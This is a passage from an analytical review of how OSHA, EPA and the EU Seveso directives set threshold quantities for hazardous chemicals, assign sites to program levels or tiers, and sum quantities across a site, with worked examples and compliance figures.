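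The petroleum institute also asked OSHA to exclude certain natural gas facilities. Natural gas that is mostly methane is lighter than air and burns too slowly in the open to produce a damaging blast. At the hearing, the institute's witness said that heat from a burning cloud would be felt for less than about 100 yards beyond it, but anyone inside would probably die. OSHA refused because of the danger from fire.

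### What commenters changed

OSHA changed six threshold quantities after the proposal:

| Substance | Proposed (lb) | Final (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Ammonia solutions (more than 44% ammonia) | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 3-Bromopropyne | 7,500 | 100 |
| Tetramethyl lead | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Peracetic acid (more than 60%) | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Allylamine | 1,500 | 1,000 |

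(Ammonia solutions and anhydrous ammonia are separate entries, and peracetic acid appears in Appendix A under two names.)

OSHA said it doubled the threshold for anhydrous ammonia "to better reflect its hazards", but gave no calculation. In the plume model, the change raises the concentration at 100 meters from about 310 to about 620 ppm. OSHA first treated 3-bromopropyne as an explosive, then cut its threshold by a factor of 75 after deciding that its toxicity was the greater danger.

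OSHA removed three chemicals that EPA had dropped from its own list. It also deleted the words "concentrations greater than 90%" from the entry for formaldehyde, saying that no such concentration exists. Four years later, the Council of the European Union kept a 90% formaldehyde entry in Seveso II.

Several industries, including steelmakers and operators of ammonia refrigeration plants, asked for exemptions. OSHA refused, agreeing with the Chemical Manufacturers Association that the key question was whether a site held the threshold quantity. Most commenters also opposed exempting small businesses, since the potential for a catastrophe depends on how much of the chemical is present, not on the size of the firm.

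### The dispute over a formula

ORC and some manufacturers wanted OSHA to replace its pooled list with a published formula, arguing that it would otherwise be hard to add chemicals later. The main candidate was the substance hazard index, which divides the concentration of vapor above a liquid at 20 °C by the concentration that is dangerous to breathe, so a poison scores higher if it evaporates readily.

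Two liquids whose vapor pressure is a tenth of normal air pressure would each produce vapor at 100,000 ppm. If the first is dangerous at 10 ppm and the second at 15 ppm, their indexes are 10,000 and about 6,700. Delaware's law regulates substances that score 8,000 or more, so it would cover only the first. ORC's cutoff was 5,000, so its list would include both.

When ORC recalculated Appendix A with its own formula, many quantities changed. Its threshold for arsine, a highly toxic gas, was 450 lb, compared with OSHA's 100 lb. For acrylyl chloride it was 200 lb, compared with OSHA's 250 lb. OSHA called ORC's approach "interesting" but replied that its own was "also correct". Two reasonable methods can differ by a factor of four or more, which suggests wide uncertainty around any one threshold.

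OSHA had proposed to use an index for chemicals developed after the standard took effect, with a threshold of 500 lb for each. Commenters objected that 500 lb was arbitrary. They also pointed out that the index relied on the industrial hygiene association's guidelines, which existed for only a few chemicals, and that using them would have given a private body a say in federal law. OSHA dropped the proposal, so each new chemical would need its own rulemaking unless OSHA found a better formula.

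Part of the index may have survived in the concentration limits that Appendix A sets for some chemicals. DOE (1996), a handbook explaining the rule to US Department of Energy contractors, said that these limits should match an index of 5,000 and that any that did not were OSHA's own judgments.

The American Paper Institute, which broadly supported Appendix A, called the list-based approach "an imperfect one" that might cover both too much and too little, but said it had found no approach that matched the real hazards more closely.

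### The budget office's objections

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules, sent OSHA its objections in September 1990. It wanted OSHA to look more closely at how likely accidents were with different types of chemicals. OSHA answered that the threshold quantities already allowed for differences between chemicals, and that each site's hazard analysis would show which precautions that site needed.

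OMB also suggested letting firms use that analysis to decide which of the other duties they needed to follow. This would have made the threshold quantity less important, because a site that crossed it could have shown that it needed only some of the program. OSHA replied that Congress had made all 14 duties compulsory.

OSHA and OMB also disagreed about the benefits. OSHA estimated that major accidents with hazardous materials killed 330 people a year, and that the standard would prevent 80% of these deaths once fully in force. OMB cited a program at a Florida power plant that had cut accidents by only 56%. OSHA replied that the plant was less hazardous and its program less complete, and that it was "not unreasonable to assume" a further reduction of 25 percentage points. This was a guess, although OSHA also cited a chemical company's evidence of larger reductions. The estimate of 330 deaths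 a year is also hard to reconcile with the accidents that OSHA named. Its four American examples, from October 1989 to May 1991, killed 51 people in all, so most of the estimated deaths would have to come from accidents it did not name.

OSHA raised its cost estimate from $638 million a year to $888.7 million for each of the first five years, in response to comments that the original estimate was too low. It expected savings, such as those from higher productivity and less property damage, to offset $719.9 million of the annual cost.

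OSHA expected the standard to cover 24,939 sites, not counting those in California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had their own laws. Its 2023 estimate was 9,049. Either the first estimate was much too high or many sites later fell outside the rule.

OMB's last proposal was for the standard to expire after five years unless it greatly reduced accidents. OSHA pointed out that the standard would take five years to come fully into force, and said that it could amend the list of chemicals if experience showed a need. The standard in force in July 2025 still had the 10,000 lb threshold for flammables.

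## How EPA ranked substances to set its quantities, 1986–1998

In 1986, six years before OSHA issued its standard, EPA considered calculating how much of each substance would do harm at a set distance, much as OSHA later did, but rejected that method. It ranked the substances by danger instead and assigned round-number quantities to the ranks. It did this first for local emergency planning and again in 1994 for the RMP.

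### Planning quantities

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, after the Bhopal leak. Under the act, a site that holds a "threshold planning quantity" of an extremely hazardous substance must notify state officials and take part in local emergency planning, but does not have to run a safety program. EPA had 30 days to set a quantity for each of the 402 substances on a list it had compiled in 1985. Otherwise, the quantity would be 2 lb for every substance, which EPA thought would overwhelm local planners with notifications.

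EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know Programs* (1986), the rule that met the deadline, compares calculating quantities with ranking substances. For the calculation, EPA used a distance of 100 meters and a concentration called the IDLH ("immediately dangerous to life and health"). The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, sets the IDLH at the highest concentration from which a healthy worker could escape within 30 minutes without lasting harm. An informal survey in West Virginia had found that homes could be as close as 25 feet to chemical storage vessels. EPA chose 100 meters partly for convenience, because dispersion models are unreliable at shorter distances.

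The calculated quantities ranged from less than 1 lb for some extremely toxic gases to millions of pounds for liquids that barely evaporate. For a single gas, the result could vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the storage pressure and the size of the hole. EPA concluded that the method's "apparent rigor" was misleading.

The ranking used the same data but only to put the substances in order. The formula was

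Index = level of concern ÷ V

The level of concern is the IDLH or, for substances without one, an estimate from animal tests, such as a tenth of the LC50. V represents how readily the substance gets into the air. It is 1 for gases and powders. For liquids it is

V = 1.6 × M^0.67 ÷ (T + 273)

Here M is the molecular weight and T is the boiling point in °C. The result is the fraction of a spilled pool, 1 centimeter deep, that evaporates each minute at the boiling point. EPA used the boiling point instead of room temperature because accidents often involve heat. A low index means a more dangerous substance, and EPA converted the index into pounds as follows:

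| Index | Planning quantity in 1986 (lb) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 10,000 |

Acrolein, a very irritating liquid used to make other chemicals, shows how the scoring works:

1. Its IDLH at the time was 5 ppm, or 0.0115 milligrams per liter of air.
2. Its molecular weight is 56 and it boils at 53 °C, so V is 1.6 × 56^0.67 ÷ 326, or 0.073.
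3. Dividing 0.0115 by 0.073 gives an index of 0.16.
4. This falls between 0.1 and 1, so the planning quantity is 500 lb.

Acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and fibers, has a molecular weight of 53 and boils at 77 °C, which gives a V of 0.065. Its IDLH was 500 ppm, or 1.1 milligrams per liter, so its index is 17 and its planning quantity is 10,000 lb. Both results match the quantities in the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Extremely Hazardous Substances and Their Threshold Planning Quantities* (2021).

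Acrylonitrile and acrolein evaporate at almost the same rate, so nearly all of the difference between their indexes comes from toxicity. Acrylonitrile's index is about 100 times acrolein's, but its planning quantity is only 20 times as large. EPA used the index to rank the substances and chose the quantities in pounds separately, using standard container sizes for the middle steps. It warned that the quantities had no precision and were not "safe" levels, because a smaller amount could cause a serious accident.

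EPA also changed the results for 30 substances by hand. It lowered the quantities for the nerve agents sarin and tabun from 100 lb to 2 lb because the index seemed to understate their toxicity. For nickel carbonyl, EPA set the threshold at any amount. For 26 substances, the planning quantity was smaller than the older reportable quantity, which is the amount whose release a site must report to the federal government. A site could therefore have to plan for a release that it would not have to report.

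The speed of the work also led to errors in the list. On the day EPA published it, the agency proposed to delete 40 of the 402 substances, which it later acknowledged it had included in error (EPA, 1996). EPA's *Extremely Hazardous Substance List and Threshold Planning Quantities* (1987) made the rule final in April 1987. The final scale runs from 1 lb to 10,000 lb, with an added step at 10 lb, and EPA still describes it as a relative measure of concern, not an absolute measure of risk.

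### Choosing the substances for the Clean Air Act list

Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act required EPA to list at least 100 substances for the new accident prevention program. Congress named 16 of them, including chlorine, ammonia, phosgene, hydrogen fluoride and methyl isocyanate, and told EPA to consider the planning list when choosing the rest. EPA had to set a threshold quantity for each substance, taking into account its toxicity, reactivity, volatility, dispersibility, combustibility or flammability.

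In January 1993 EPA proposed 100 toxic substances, 62 flammable ones and a class of explosives. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994), the final rule, explains the choices. For toxicity, EPA kept the planning list's cut-offs. A substance qualified if it had any one of these:

- an LC50 of 0.5 milligrams per liter of air or less, in a test of up to eight hours
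- an LD50 of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight or less through the skin
- an LD50 of 25 milligrams per kilogram or less by mouth

A toxic substance also had to be in commercial production and have a vapor pressure of at least 0.5 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg). Normal air pressure is 760 mm Hg, and water at room temperature has a vapor pressure of about 18 mm Hg. EPA took the 0.5 figure from toluene diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane foam and the least volatile of the substances Congress had named.

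Commenters replied that Congress had named toluene diisocyanate because of its accident history, so its vapor pressure was not a good basis for judging other chemicals. Several proposed 20 mm Hg without explaining why. EPA agreed that 0.5 mm Hg was too low and raised the cut-off to 10 mm Hg. It reasoned that staff could usually contain a spill of a less volatile liquid before enough evaporated to harm people off site.

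This is a good reason to raise the cut-off, but not to set it at 10 in particular. In EPA's 1986 formula, the evaporation rate is proportional to vapor pressure, so it does not jump at any value. The change removed 18 chemicals from the list, including aniline, concentrated hydrogen peroxide and acetone cyanohydrin. Toluene diisocyanate, whose vapor pressure is far below the new cut-off, stayed on the list because Congress had required its inclusion.

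EPA had also proposed listing sulfuric acid, phenol, parathion and nitrobenzene, mainly because of their accident records. Commenters argued that the law did not allow this. EPA disagreed and said that transport accidents and releases that led only to evacuations were also relevant evidence. But it dropped all four substances because the records were too weak. Sulfuric acid hardly evaporates, and some of the vapor clouds in its accident reports had come from oleum, a fuming mixture of sulfuric acid and sulfur trioxide, which EPA listed instead.

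EPA also removed methyl bromide, because the law barred it from listing chemicals already regulated for damaging the ozone layer, and moved vinyl chloride to the flammable list. That left 77 toxic substances. The notes to the list give a history of accidents as a reason for only two of them, oleum and strong hydrochloric acid.

### From ranks to pounds

The 1993 proposal gave the toxic substances thresholds between 500 and 10,000 lb. Fifteen of these were lower than OSHA's. Commenters objected that workers are in more immediate danger from a leak than the public, so EPA's thresholds should not be stricter than OSHA's. EPA kept its ranking method but raised the top of the scale, and the final thresholds were 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lb. The smallest is about the contents of a drum, and EPA described the largest as a typical handling quantity.

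These changes raised the thresholds of 71 of the 77 substances. Afterward, only methyl chloride had a lower threshold under EPA's rule than under OSHA's, because EPA gave it the 10,000 lb threshold for flammables. The thresholds rose although the method had not changed, which shows that ranking substances is of little help in choosing the right number of pounds.

The 1994 rule describes the ranking only as a combination of toxicity and volatility. The 1986 index, with the IDLH values of the time, puts these six substances in the same order as their 1994 thresholds:

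| Substance | State at 25 °C | 1986 index | EPA threshold, 1994 (lb) | OSHA threshold (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Gas | 0.008 | 500 | 100 |
| Chlorine | Gas | 0.09 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Acrolein | Liquid | 0.16 | 5,000 | 150 |
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | Gas | 0.35 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Methyl isocyanate | Liquid | 0.6 | 10,000 | 250 |
| Acrylonitrile | Liquid | 17 | 20,000 | 10,000 (as a flammable liquid) |

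From phosgene to acrylonitrile the index rises about 2,000-fold, but EPA's threshold rises only 40-fold.

EPA's threshold for methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, is 10,000 lb, the same as for ammonia. It is 40 times OSHA's threshold and about 30 times the quantity in Seveso III. In the plume model that OSHA used, that amount would produce about 180 ppm at 100 meters, or nine times the IDLH of the early 1990s.

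Much of the gap between EPA and OSHA comes from how each agency handled liquids. OSHA assumed that the whole amount would escape as vapor within an hour. EPA divided by V to get its index. V is 0.077 for methyl isocyanate and 1 for a gas, so the liquid is rated 13 times less dangerous than an equally toxic gas. Yet at a V of 0.077, a boiling pool would be gone in about 13 minutes. At Bhopal, the accident that led to the law, the methyl isocyanate had reacted with water and produced heat, as EPA noted in 1994, so the lower danger rating for liquids is hard to defend in that case. NIOSH has since cut the IDLH for methyl isocyanate from 20 to 3 ppm, which would lower its index to about 0.09, but EPA's threshold is still 10,000 lb.

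### The alternatives

Some commenters wanted EPA to choose its toxic substances with the substance hazard index, the ratio of vapor concentration to toxicity, which Delaware used. They suggested a cut-off of 1,000, which would have produced a list closer to OSHA's. The American Petroleum Institute's *Management of Process Hazards* (1990) used a cut-off of 5,000, and Delaware's was higher. EPA objected that nobody had given a technical basis for 1,000.

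EPA's more basic objection was that a single ratio allows high volatility to make up for low toxicity. A gas at normal air pressure that is dangerous only at 1,000 ppm scores 1,000, the same as a liquid with a vapor pressure of 0.76 mm Hg that is dangerous at 1 ppm. Separate cut-offs for toxicity and volatility exclude both weakly toxic substances and liquids that hardly evaporate. EPA accepted the index as a way to rank substances already on a list, and its own method for setting thresholds was similar.

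EPA also asked for comments on calculating each threshold as the amount of vapor needed to reach the IDLH at 100 meters. EPA had rejected this approach in 1986, and commenters generally did not support it either.

A few commenters preferred the existing planning quantities, so that each chemical would have the same number under both EPA programs. EPA refused because exceeding a planning quantity leads only to notification and local planning, while exceeding a new threshold would trigger a compulsory prevention program. It thought the heavier duties should start at larger amounts. The threshold is 10 times the planning quantity for acrolein and 20 times for allylamine.

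Many commenters asked EPA to adopt OSHA's thresholds, which would have been simpler for sites under both rules. EPA acknowledged the practical value of consistency, but the Clean Air Act required it to explain its thresholds using specified factors that OSHA had not been required to use. EPA also needed a method for setting thresholds for any chemicals added later, which OSHA's rule lacked. Anyone can petition EPA to add or remove a substance, and EPA must decide within 18 months.

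The last proposal would have adjusted each site's thresholds for factors such as population density, safety devices and the operator's experience. EPA replied that it could not devise such a method for the whole country, especially for chemicals with as many uses as chlorine and ammonia. It left local conditions to the later rule on safety duties.

### Flammables and explosives

EPA gave all 63 flammable substances the same threshold, 10,000 lb, instead of ranking them. It justified this quantity with accident reports and modeling of vapor cloud explosions. It listed gases and liquids that met the criteria for the National Fire Protection Association's highest flammability rating, which for liquids are a flash point below 22.8 °C and a boiling point below 37.8 °C. Pentane, which is on the boundary between two Seveso categories, clearly meets both limits. Unlike OSHA, EPA did not include ordinary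 flammable liquids with higher boiling points.

The natural gas industry argued that methane was too light to form a dangerous cloud, and others asked EPA to exempt liquids in unpressurized tanks. EPA refused both requests. It put off a decision on fuel burned on site, which Congress settled in 1999 with a wider exemption. EPA expected the 1994 list to cover about 118,000 facilities, including 107,000 that were not manufacturers, such as propane retailers and users, waterworks and cold stores. The 1999 exemption helps explain why the program now covers only about 11,500 facilities.

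The explosives on the list were those the Department of Transportation classed as Division 1.1, meaning that almost the whole load can explode at once. Their threshold was 5,000 lb, the amount that could produce a blast overpressure of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 meters. OSHA had used the same distance for reactive chemicals but a lower pressure, 2.3 pounds per square inch, so EPA's rule for the public allowed a stronger blast at 100 meters than OSHA's rule for workers.

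### The general duty clause

EPA acknowledged that amounts below its thresholds could still be dangerous and that many hazardous substances were not on its list. For both problems it relied on the general duty clause that Congress had put in section 112(r). Operators who handle any amount of a listed substance or "any other extremely hazardous substance" must identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe site, and limit the consequences of any release. When EPA dropped sulfuric acid and the 18 less volatile chemicals, it pointed out that the clause still applied to them.

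Some companies opposed the listing of explosives and natural gas because they thought it would bring them under the clause. EPA replied that the clause already covered them. It relied on a 1989 Senate committee report stating that a release causing death or serious injury would create a presumption that the substance was extremely hazardous. The clause is therefore very broad, but the presumption arises only after the harm. Operators can use a threshold to determine in advance whether the program applies, but under the clause they must judge how much safety is enough. Commenters on the 1993 proposal asked EPA for guidance on how to comply, and when EPA issued the final rule it was still studying how the clause related to OSHA's similar duty.

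### The removal of explosives

More than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users of explosives, had opposed the explosives listing, pointing out that at least five federal agencies already regulated explosives. One of these, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, required minimum distances between explosives stores and inhabited buildings, based on a lower blast pressure than EPA's 3 pounds per square inch. EPA answered in 1994 that other agencies' rules did not change the properties of the substances and were relevant only to the safety duties. EPA also found that the existing rules did not ensure that firefighters and local planners knew enough about the sites.

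The Institute of Makers of Explosives and the American Petroleum Institute challenged the list in the federal appeals court in Washington. After settlement talks, EPA proposed in *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1996) to remove all explosives from the list, because it now concluded that the distance rules protected the public better than its own listing would.

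In return, the institute's member companies would post signs at their sites warning people never to fight explosive fires. They would also tell local authorities about new storage sites and write emergency plans for permanent sites with 5,000 lb or more where no other rule required one. This private agreement kept EPA's threshold, but it did not bind companies outside the institute, which would only receive a letter describing it.

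EPA's case for removing explosives from the list was strongest on blast, where the distance rules were already stricter than its threshold. The case was weaker on information for firefighters, because a voluntary promise by some companies replaced a legal duty on all of them. EPA changed the list on 18 December 1997 and published the rule in the Federal Register the following month (EPA, 1998). Explosives have had no threshold quantity under the RMP since then, although the general duty clause can still apply to a site where they explode and kill someone.

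## Duties that rise with quantity: two Seveso tiers and three EPA program levels, 1996

OSHA's standard imposes the same 14 duties on a process just above a substance's single threshold quantity as on one that holds a hundred times as much. In 1996 both EPA and the Council of the European Union adopted graduated duties instead. The Council's Seveso II directive set a second, larger quantity for each substance. EPA kept one quantity per substance and sorted processes by their surroundings, their industry and whether OSHA already regulated them.

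### What each Seveso tier must do

Seveso III, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), keeps the two tiers. Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. They must notify the authority in writing of which dangerous substances are on the site, in what quantity and physical form, and what in the surroundings could cause or worsen an accident. They must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out their aims and management's responsibilities, and review it at least every five years.

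The operator of an upper-tier establishment must also:

- write a safety report that identifies possible major accidents, shows that the site has the necessary safeguards, and helps planners decide what to allow nearby
- draw up an internal emergency plan for the site
- give the authorities the information they need to write an external emergency plan for the surrounding area, which they must do within two years
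- run a full safety management system, where a lower-tier site may use simpler arrangements

Authorities must inspect upper-tier sites every 12 months and lower-tier sites every 36 months, unless they set the frequency through a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards.

The largest difference between the tiers is the safety report, which only upper-tier operators must write. The authority must examine the report and send the operator its conclusions before a new site starts up, and it can prohibit the site from opening. A lower-tier operator has to submit its prevention policy only where national law requires it, so the authority may not read the policy until it inspects the site.

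### The derogation for substances that cannot cause a major accident

Seveso II allowed a shorter safety report for upper-tier sites whose substance could not cause a major accident. Authorities rarely used this derogation, and one likely reason is that it offered sites little, since they stayed in the upper tier and still had to write a report.

Seveso III replaced the concession for single sites with a procedure for whole substances. A member state can notify the Commission that a substance poses no major-accident hazard. The Commission then assesses whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a major accident under any reasonably foreseeable conditions. It considers the substance's physical form, properties that affect how it spreads (such as vapor pressure), and its maximum concentration in mixtures. Marshall had stressed similar factors in 1982.

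A substance that passes the test would leave the directive entirely, a much bigger benefit than a shorter report. But "impossible" is a demanding test, and the Parliament and the Council would have to pass new legislation to exclude the substance. An operator with an unusually harmless stock can no longer use this route to get relief for its own site.

After reading a site's safety report, an authority can decide, giving its reasons, that the site needs no external emergency plan. According to the European Commission, the most common reason is that an accident's effects would not extend beyond the site boundary.

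### How EPA assigns a program level

EPA uses a similar idea to define its lowest level. Under the EPA rule of June 1996, a process qualifies for Program 1 if it meets three conditions:

- no "public receptor" lies within reach of the worst-case release, which is EPA's prescribed calculation of how far harm would extend if the largest vessel lost its contents
- no accidental release from the process has caused certain kinds of off-site harm in the past five years
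- the operator has coordinated its emergency response with local responders

Public receptors include homes, schools, hospitals, offices, factories and parks outside the site.

A process that does not qualify for Program 1 goes into Program 3 if OSHA's PSM standard covers it or if it belongs to a listed industry. The 1996 list had nine industries, including pulp mills, oil refineries and makers of plastics and nitrogen fertilizers. Every other covered process goes into Program 2. EPA assigns the level to each process separately, so one site can have processes in all three levels.

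The table shows the duties in the 1996 rule.

| Duty | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scenario and five-year accident history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less extreme "alternative" release scenarios | No | Yes | Yes |
| Management system with a person or post in charge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study of what could go wrong | No | Hazard review | Process hazard analysis |
| Operating procedures, training, maintenance, incident investigations, audits | No | Simplified | Same as PSM |
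| Controls on process changes, startups, contractors and welding; employee participation | No | No | Same as PSM |
| Emergency response | Coordinate with local responders | Plan and program | Plan and program |
| Risk management plan filed with EPA | Short | Yes | Yes |

EPA estimated that keeping the documentation would take 10 to 180 hours at a Program 2 site and 52 to 1,200 hours at a Program 3 site.

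In 2024 EPA extended employee participation requirements to Program 2. It also required Program 3 refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies, and some of them to install safeguards. EPA's February 2026 proposal would remove the duty to install safeguards. EPA expects that change to save about $169 million a year, out of $235 to $240 million for the whole proposal. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (Spencer Fane, 2026), from a law firm, still described the changes as a proposal on 7 August 2026.

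### How many sites are at each level

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), a draft study of the 2024 rule's costs, gives the latest breakdown by program level. It counts only facilities, each at the strictest level that applies to any of its processes, while the 1996 forecast counted both facilities and processes.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes, 1996 forecast | 410 (0.4%) | 47,700 (51.9%) | 43,800 (47.7%) |
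| Facilities, 1996 forecast | 360 (0.5%) | 40,200 (60.9%) | 25,500 (38.6%) |
| Facilities, end of 2020 | 660 (5.6%) | 3,975 (33.9%) | 7,105 (60.5%) |

The 2020 figures probably understate Program 1's share of processes, because a remote Program 1 tank at a refinery is counted under the refinery's Program 3 entry. The forecast for Program 2 included propane retailers and users, many of which were no longer covered after Congress exempted fuels in 1999.

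Farm-supply distributors and government-owned waterworks now make up 86% of Program 2 facilities. Many are there because OSHA exempts retailers from the PSM standard and federal law bars the agency from regulating state and local government employers. As EPA acknowledges in its study, a city-owned waterworks in a state where federal OSHA enforces the rules is therefore in Program 2, while a private one with the same process is in Program 3. The list of industries that also places processes in Program 3 makes little difference, because all but 174 of the 4,769 processes in those industries were at sites that reported being subject to the PSM standard.

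### One ammonia dealer under both systems

In 1996 the fertilizer industry told EPA that a typical ammonia retailer handled 200 US tons (about 181 tonnes). Suppose a dealer in Iowa and another in France each hold that much, with houses nearby.

1. The Iowa dealer has 400,000 lb, 40 times EPA's threshold of 10,000 lb. Houses within reach of the worst case rule out Program 1, and OSHA's retail exemption keeps the dealer out of Program 3, so it is in Program 2.
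2. The French dealer is above Seveso's lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes and below the upper-tier quantity of 200, so it is in the lower tier.
3. If both add 19 tonnes, the French dealer moves into the upper tier and must write a safety report. The Iowa dealer stays in Program 2 and must update its plan if its worst case changes.
4. If both move to a place where nobody lives or works within reach of the worst case, the Iowa dealer can drop to Program 1, provided it has a clean record. The French dealer stays in the upper tier, although the authority might waive the external emergency plan.

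Few American dealers are that isolated. Of the 3,315 farm-supply distributors in the program at the end of 2020, only three were in Program 1.

A refrigerated warehouse with 10 US tons (about 9 tonnes) of ammonia and no other dangerous substance would be outside the Seveso rules. In the United States, it would be in Program 3 if a release could reach its neighbors, because the PSM standard covers ammonia refrigeration. It would then have heavier duties than the Iowa dealer, which holds at least 20 times as much ammonia. EPA defended this in 1996 by saying that many refrigeration systems had already had accidents that affected the community.

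### EPA's reasons and the objections

EPA's first proposal, in 1993, would have put every covered process under what became Program 3. EPA later concluded that this would have severely harmed small manufacturers and produced plans of 1,000 pages or more at large, complex sites. In March 1995 it proposed three tiers.

Only two of the 57 commenters on the principle opposed it. They argued that the Clean Air Act required a full prevention program at every covered site and that Congress had rejected exemptions. One commenter added that EPA had already allowed for differences between sites when it set the thresholds. EPA replied that the thresholds reflected only the dangers of the substances, and that Congress had told it to consider size and type of operation when writing the safety duties. The thresholds in the 1994 list take no account of local conditions, which supports EPA's first point.

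Commenters disagreed more about how to assign sites to tiers. EPA had proposed to reserve the strictest tier mainly for sites with 100 or more employees in certain industries. Critics replied that workforce size was a poor guide to hazard, that the rule would reward firms for cutting jobs, and that small firms might have less money for safety. EPA dropped the criterion. Larger sites had reported more and larger releases, but EPA suspected that they were just better at reporting them.

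Many commenters wanted a risk score for each site, based on factors such as quantity, toxicity and the number of people nearby, but EPA knew of no generally accepted formula. Delaware had tried a simple version with fewer than 100 sites, whereas EPA expected to regulate 66,000. Small firms in Delaware had needed state officials to tell them whether the rules applied.

EPA also rejected quantity as a measure of risk, writing that "Chemical quantity alone does not accurately relate to risk" because location and handling can greatly change people's exposure. That reasoning fits poorly with a rule that uses quantity alone to decide which sites it covers. EPA could answer that the threshold is only a simple first filter, and that the program levels then account for location and handling. Seveso's second threshold is harder to defend this way because it alone decides whether a site must write a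 safety report.

EPA did not use the number of neighbors to separate Program 2 from Program 3, reasoning that a complex process needs detailed controls even if few people live nearby. It kept its list of industries, which it had chosen because a large share of their sites had reported serious accidents. Fifty-seven commenters supported the list and 28 opposed it, with many of the opponents calling it arbitrary. EPA did not use each site's own accident record to separate the programs, because serious accidents are so rare that even ten years without one may not show that a site is safe.

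Eligibility for Program 1 depends partly on a site's accident record. Some commenters objected that an operator might have fixed the cause of an accident, but EPA kept the condition as a "reality check" on the worst-case calculation. EPA stopped counting evacuations, however, because operators and local officials might avoid ordering them to protect a site's Program 1 status. Other commenters wanted Program 1 processes exempted completely. EPA answered that the law did not allow this, and that an operator would have to do most of the work anyway to prove that a process qualified.

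In the 2023 study, Program 3 facilities reported about 11 accidents a year per 1,000 facilities from 2016 to 2020, compared with about 3 in Program 2 and 5 in Program 1. This gives rough support for putting the strictest duties on Program 3, although some of the difference arises because refineries and chemical plants run more processes per site. The Program 1 rate rests on only 16 accidents in five years and includes accidents that did harm only on the site, so it does not show that the worst-case test failed.

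### Compliance with the Seveso duties, 2019–2022

The newest figures on how well the Seveso duties work in practice come from the European Commission's 2025 report, which relies mainly on self-reporting by the 27 member states. On average, 96% of upper-tier establishments had an external emergency plan or permission to do without one. The Commission attributes the remaining 4%, which would be about 190 sites, to breaches of the directive or errors in reporting.

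Authorities must review and test each external emergency plan at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not tested 21% of the plans within that time. Member states mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, while some cited shortages of staff or money. The share of plans tested on time had been higher in the previous period, 2015 to 2018. The pandemic may explain the drop, but the figures for 2023 to 2026, due in 2027, will give better evidence of whether it does.

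Authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period. The directive allows longer intervals based on a systematic appraisal, so less frequent inspection of the other 35% is not necessarily a breach. The share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%.

For 96% of upper-tier sites, authorities or operators had told people nearby what to do in an accident, up from 91%. The directive requires them to do this regularly and without being asked. Twenty-two member states used the internet, the most common method, and five used leaflets. A web page reaches only people who look for it, so the 96% may overstate how many neighbors know what to do.

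These percentages show whether plans and inspections exist, but not how good they are. Closures are better evidence of what inspectors found. Authorities must shut down a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient, and in these four years nine member states closed 67 establishments, or 0.6% of the total. The other 18 reported no closures.

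## Which quantities are added together, and disputes over split inventories

The rules differ in which quantities an operator must add together before comparing the total with a threshold. A Seveso operator counts nearly all the dangerous substances on a site, generally including a spare cylinder in a distant laboratory, a delivery that will leave the next day, and a different toxic substance in the next tank. Under the OSHA and EPA rules, an operator counts one substance in one process at a time, and some companies have challenged OSHA's view of what belongs to a process.

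### Adding fractions across a Seveso site

The directive applies if an establishment's largest stock of any single substance reaches the qualifying quantity. If none does, the operator must use the summation rule, which the European Parliament and Council put in the notes to the list of substances:

Sum = q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

Here q is the amount held of each substance or category, and Q is its qualifying quantity. The operator does the calculation once with the lower-tier quantities and once with the upper-tier ones. A sum of 1 or more puts the site in that tier. For a site with 4 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, it works out as follows:

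| Substance | Held (tonnes) | Fraction of lower-tier quantity | Fraction of upper-tier quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| Ammonia | 30 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 30/200 = 0.15 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The site is a lower-tier establishment, although neither gas would bring it under the directive alone.

The operator works out separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to aquatic life. The directive applies if any sum reaches 1. Chlorine and ammonia both belong in the health sum because they are toxic to breathe. Suppose a site has 200 kg of phosgene, two-thirds of its lower-tier quantity, and 40 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, four-fifths of its lower-tier quantity. The phosgene counts only toward the health sum and the fuel only toward the physical one, so the site stays outside the directive even though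 the two fractions add up to 1.47.

A named substance keeps its own qualifying quantity in the sum, even when the operator adds it to unnamed substances from a hazard category. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives this interpretation. Its answers come from discussions between the Commission and the expert group and have no legal force, since only the European Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The choice of quantity can decide whether a site reaches the lower tier, which requires a sum of at least 1. For 5 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of unnamed substances whose category has a lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes, the sum is 5/10 + 25/50, or exactly 1. Using the category's quantity for chlorine would give 30/50, or 0.6.

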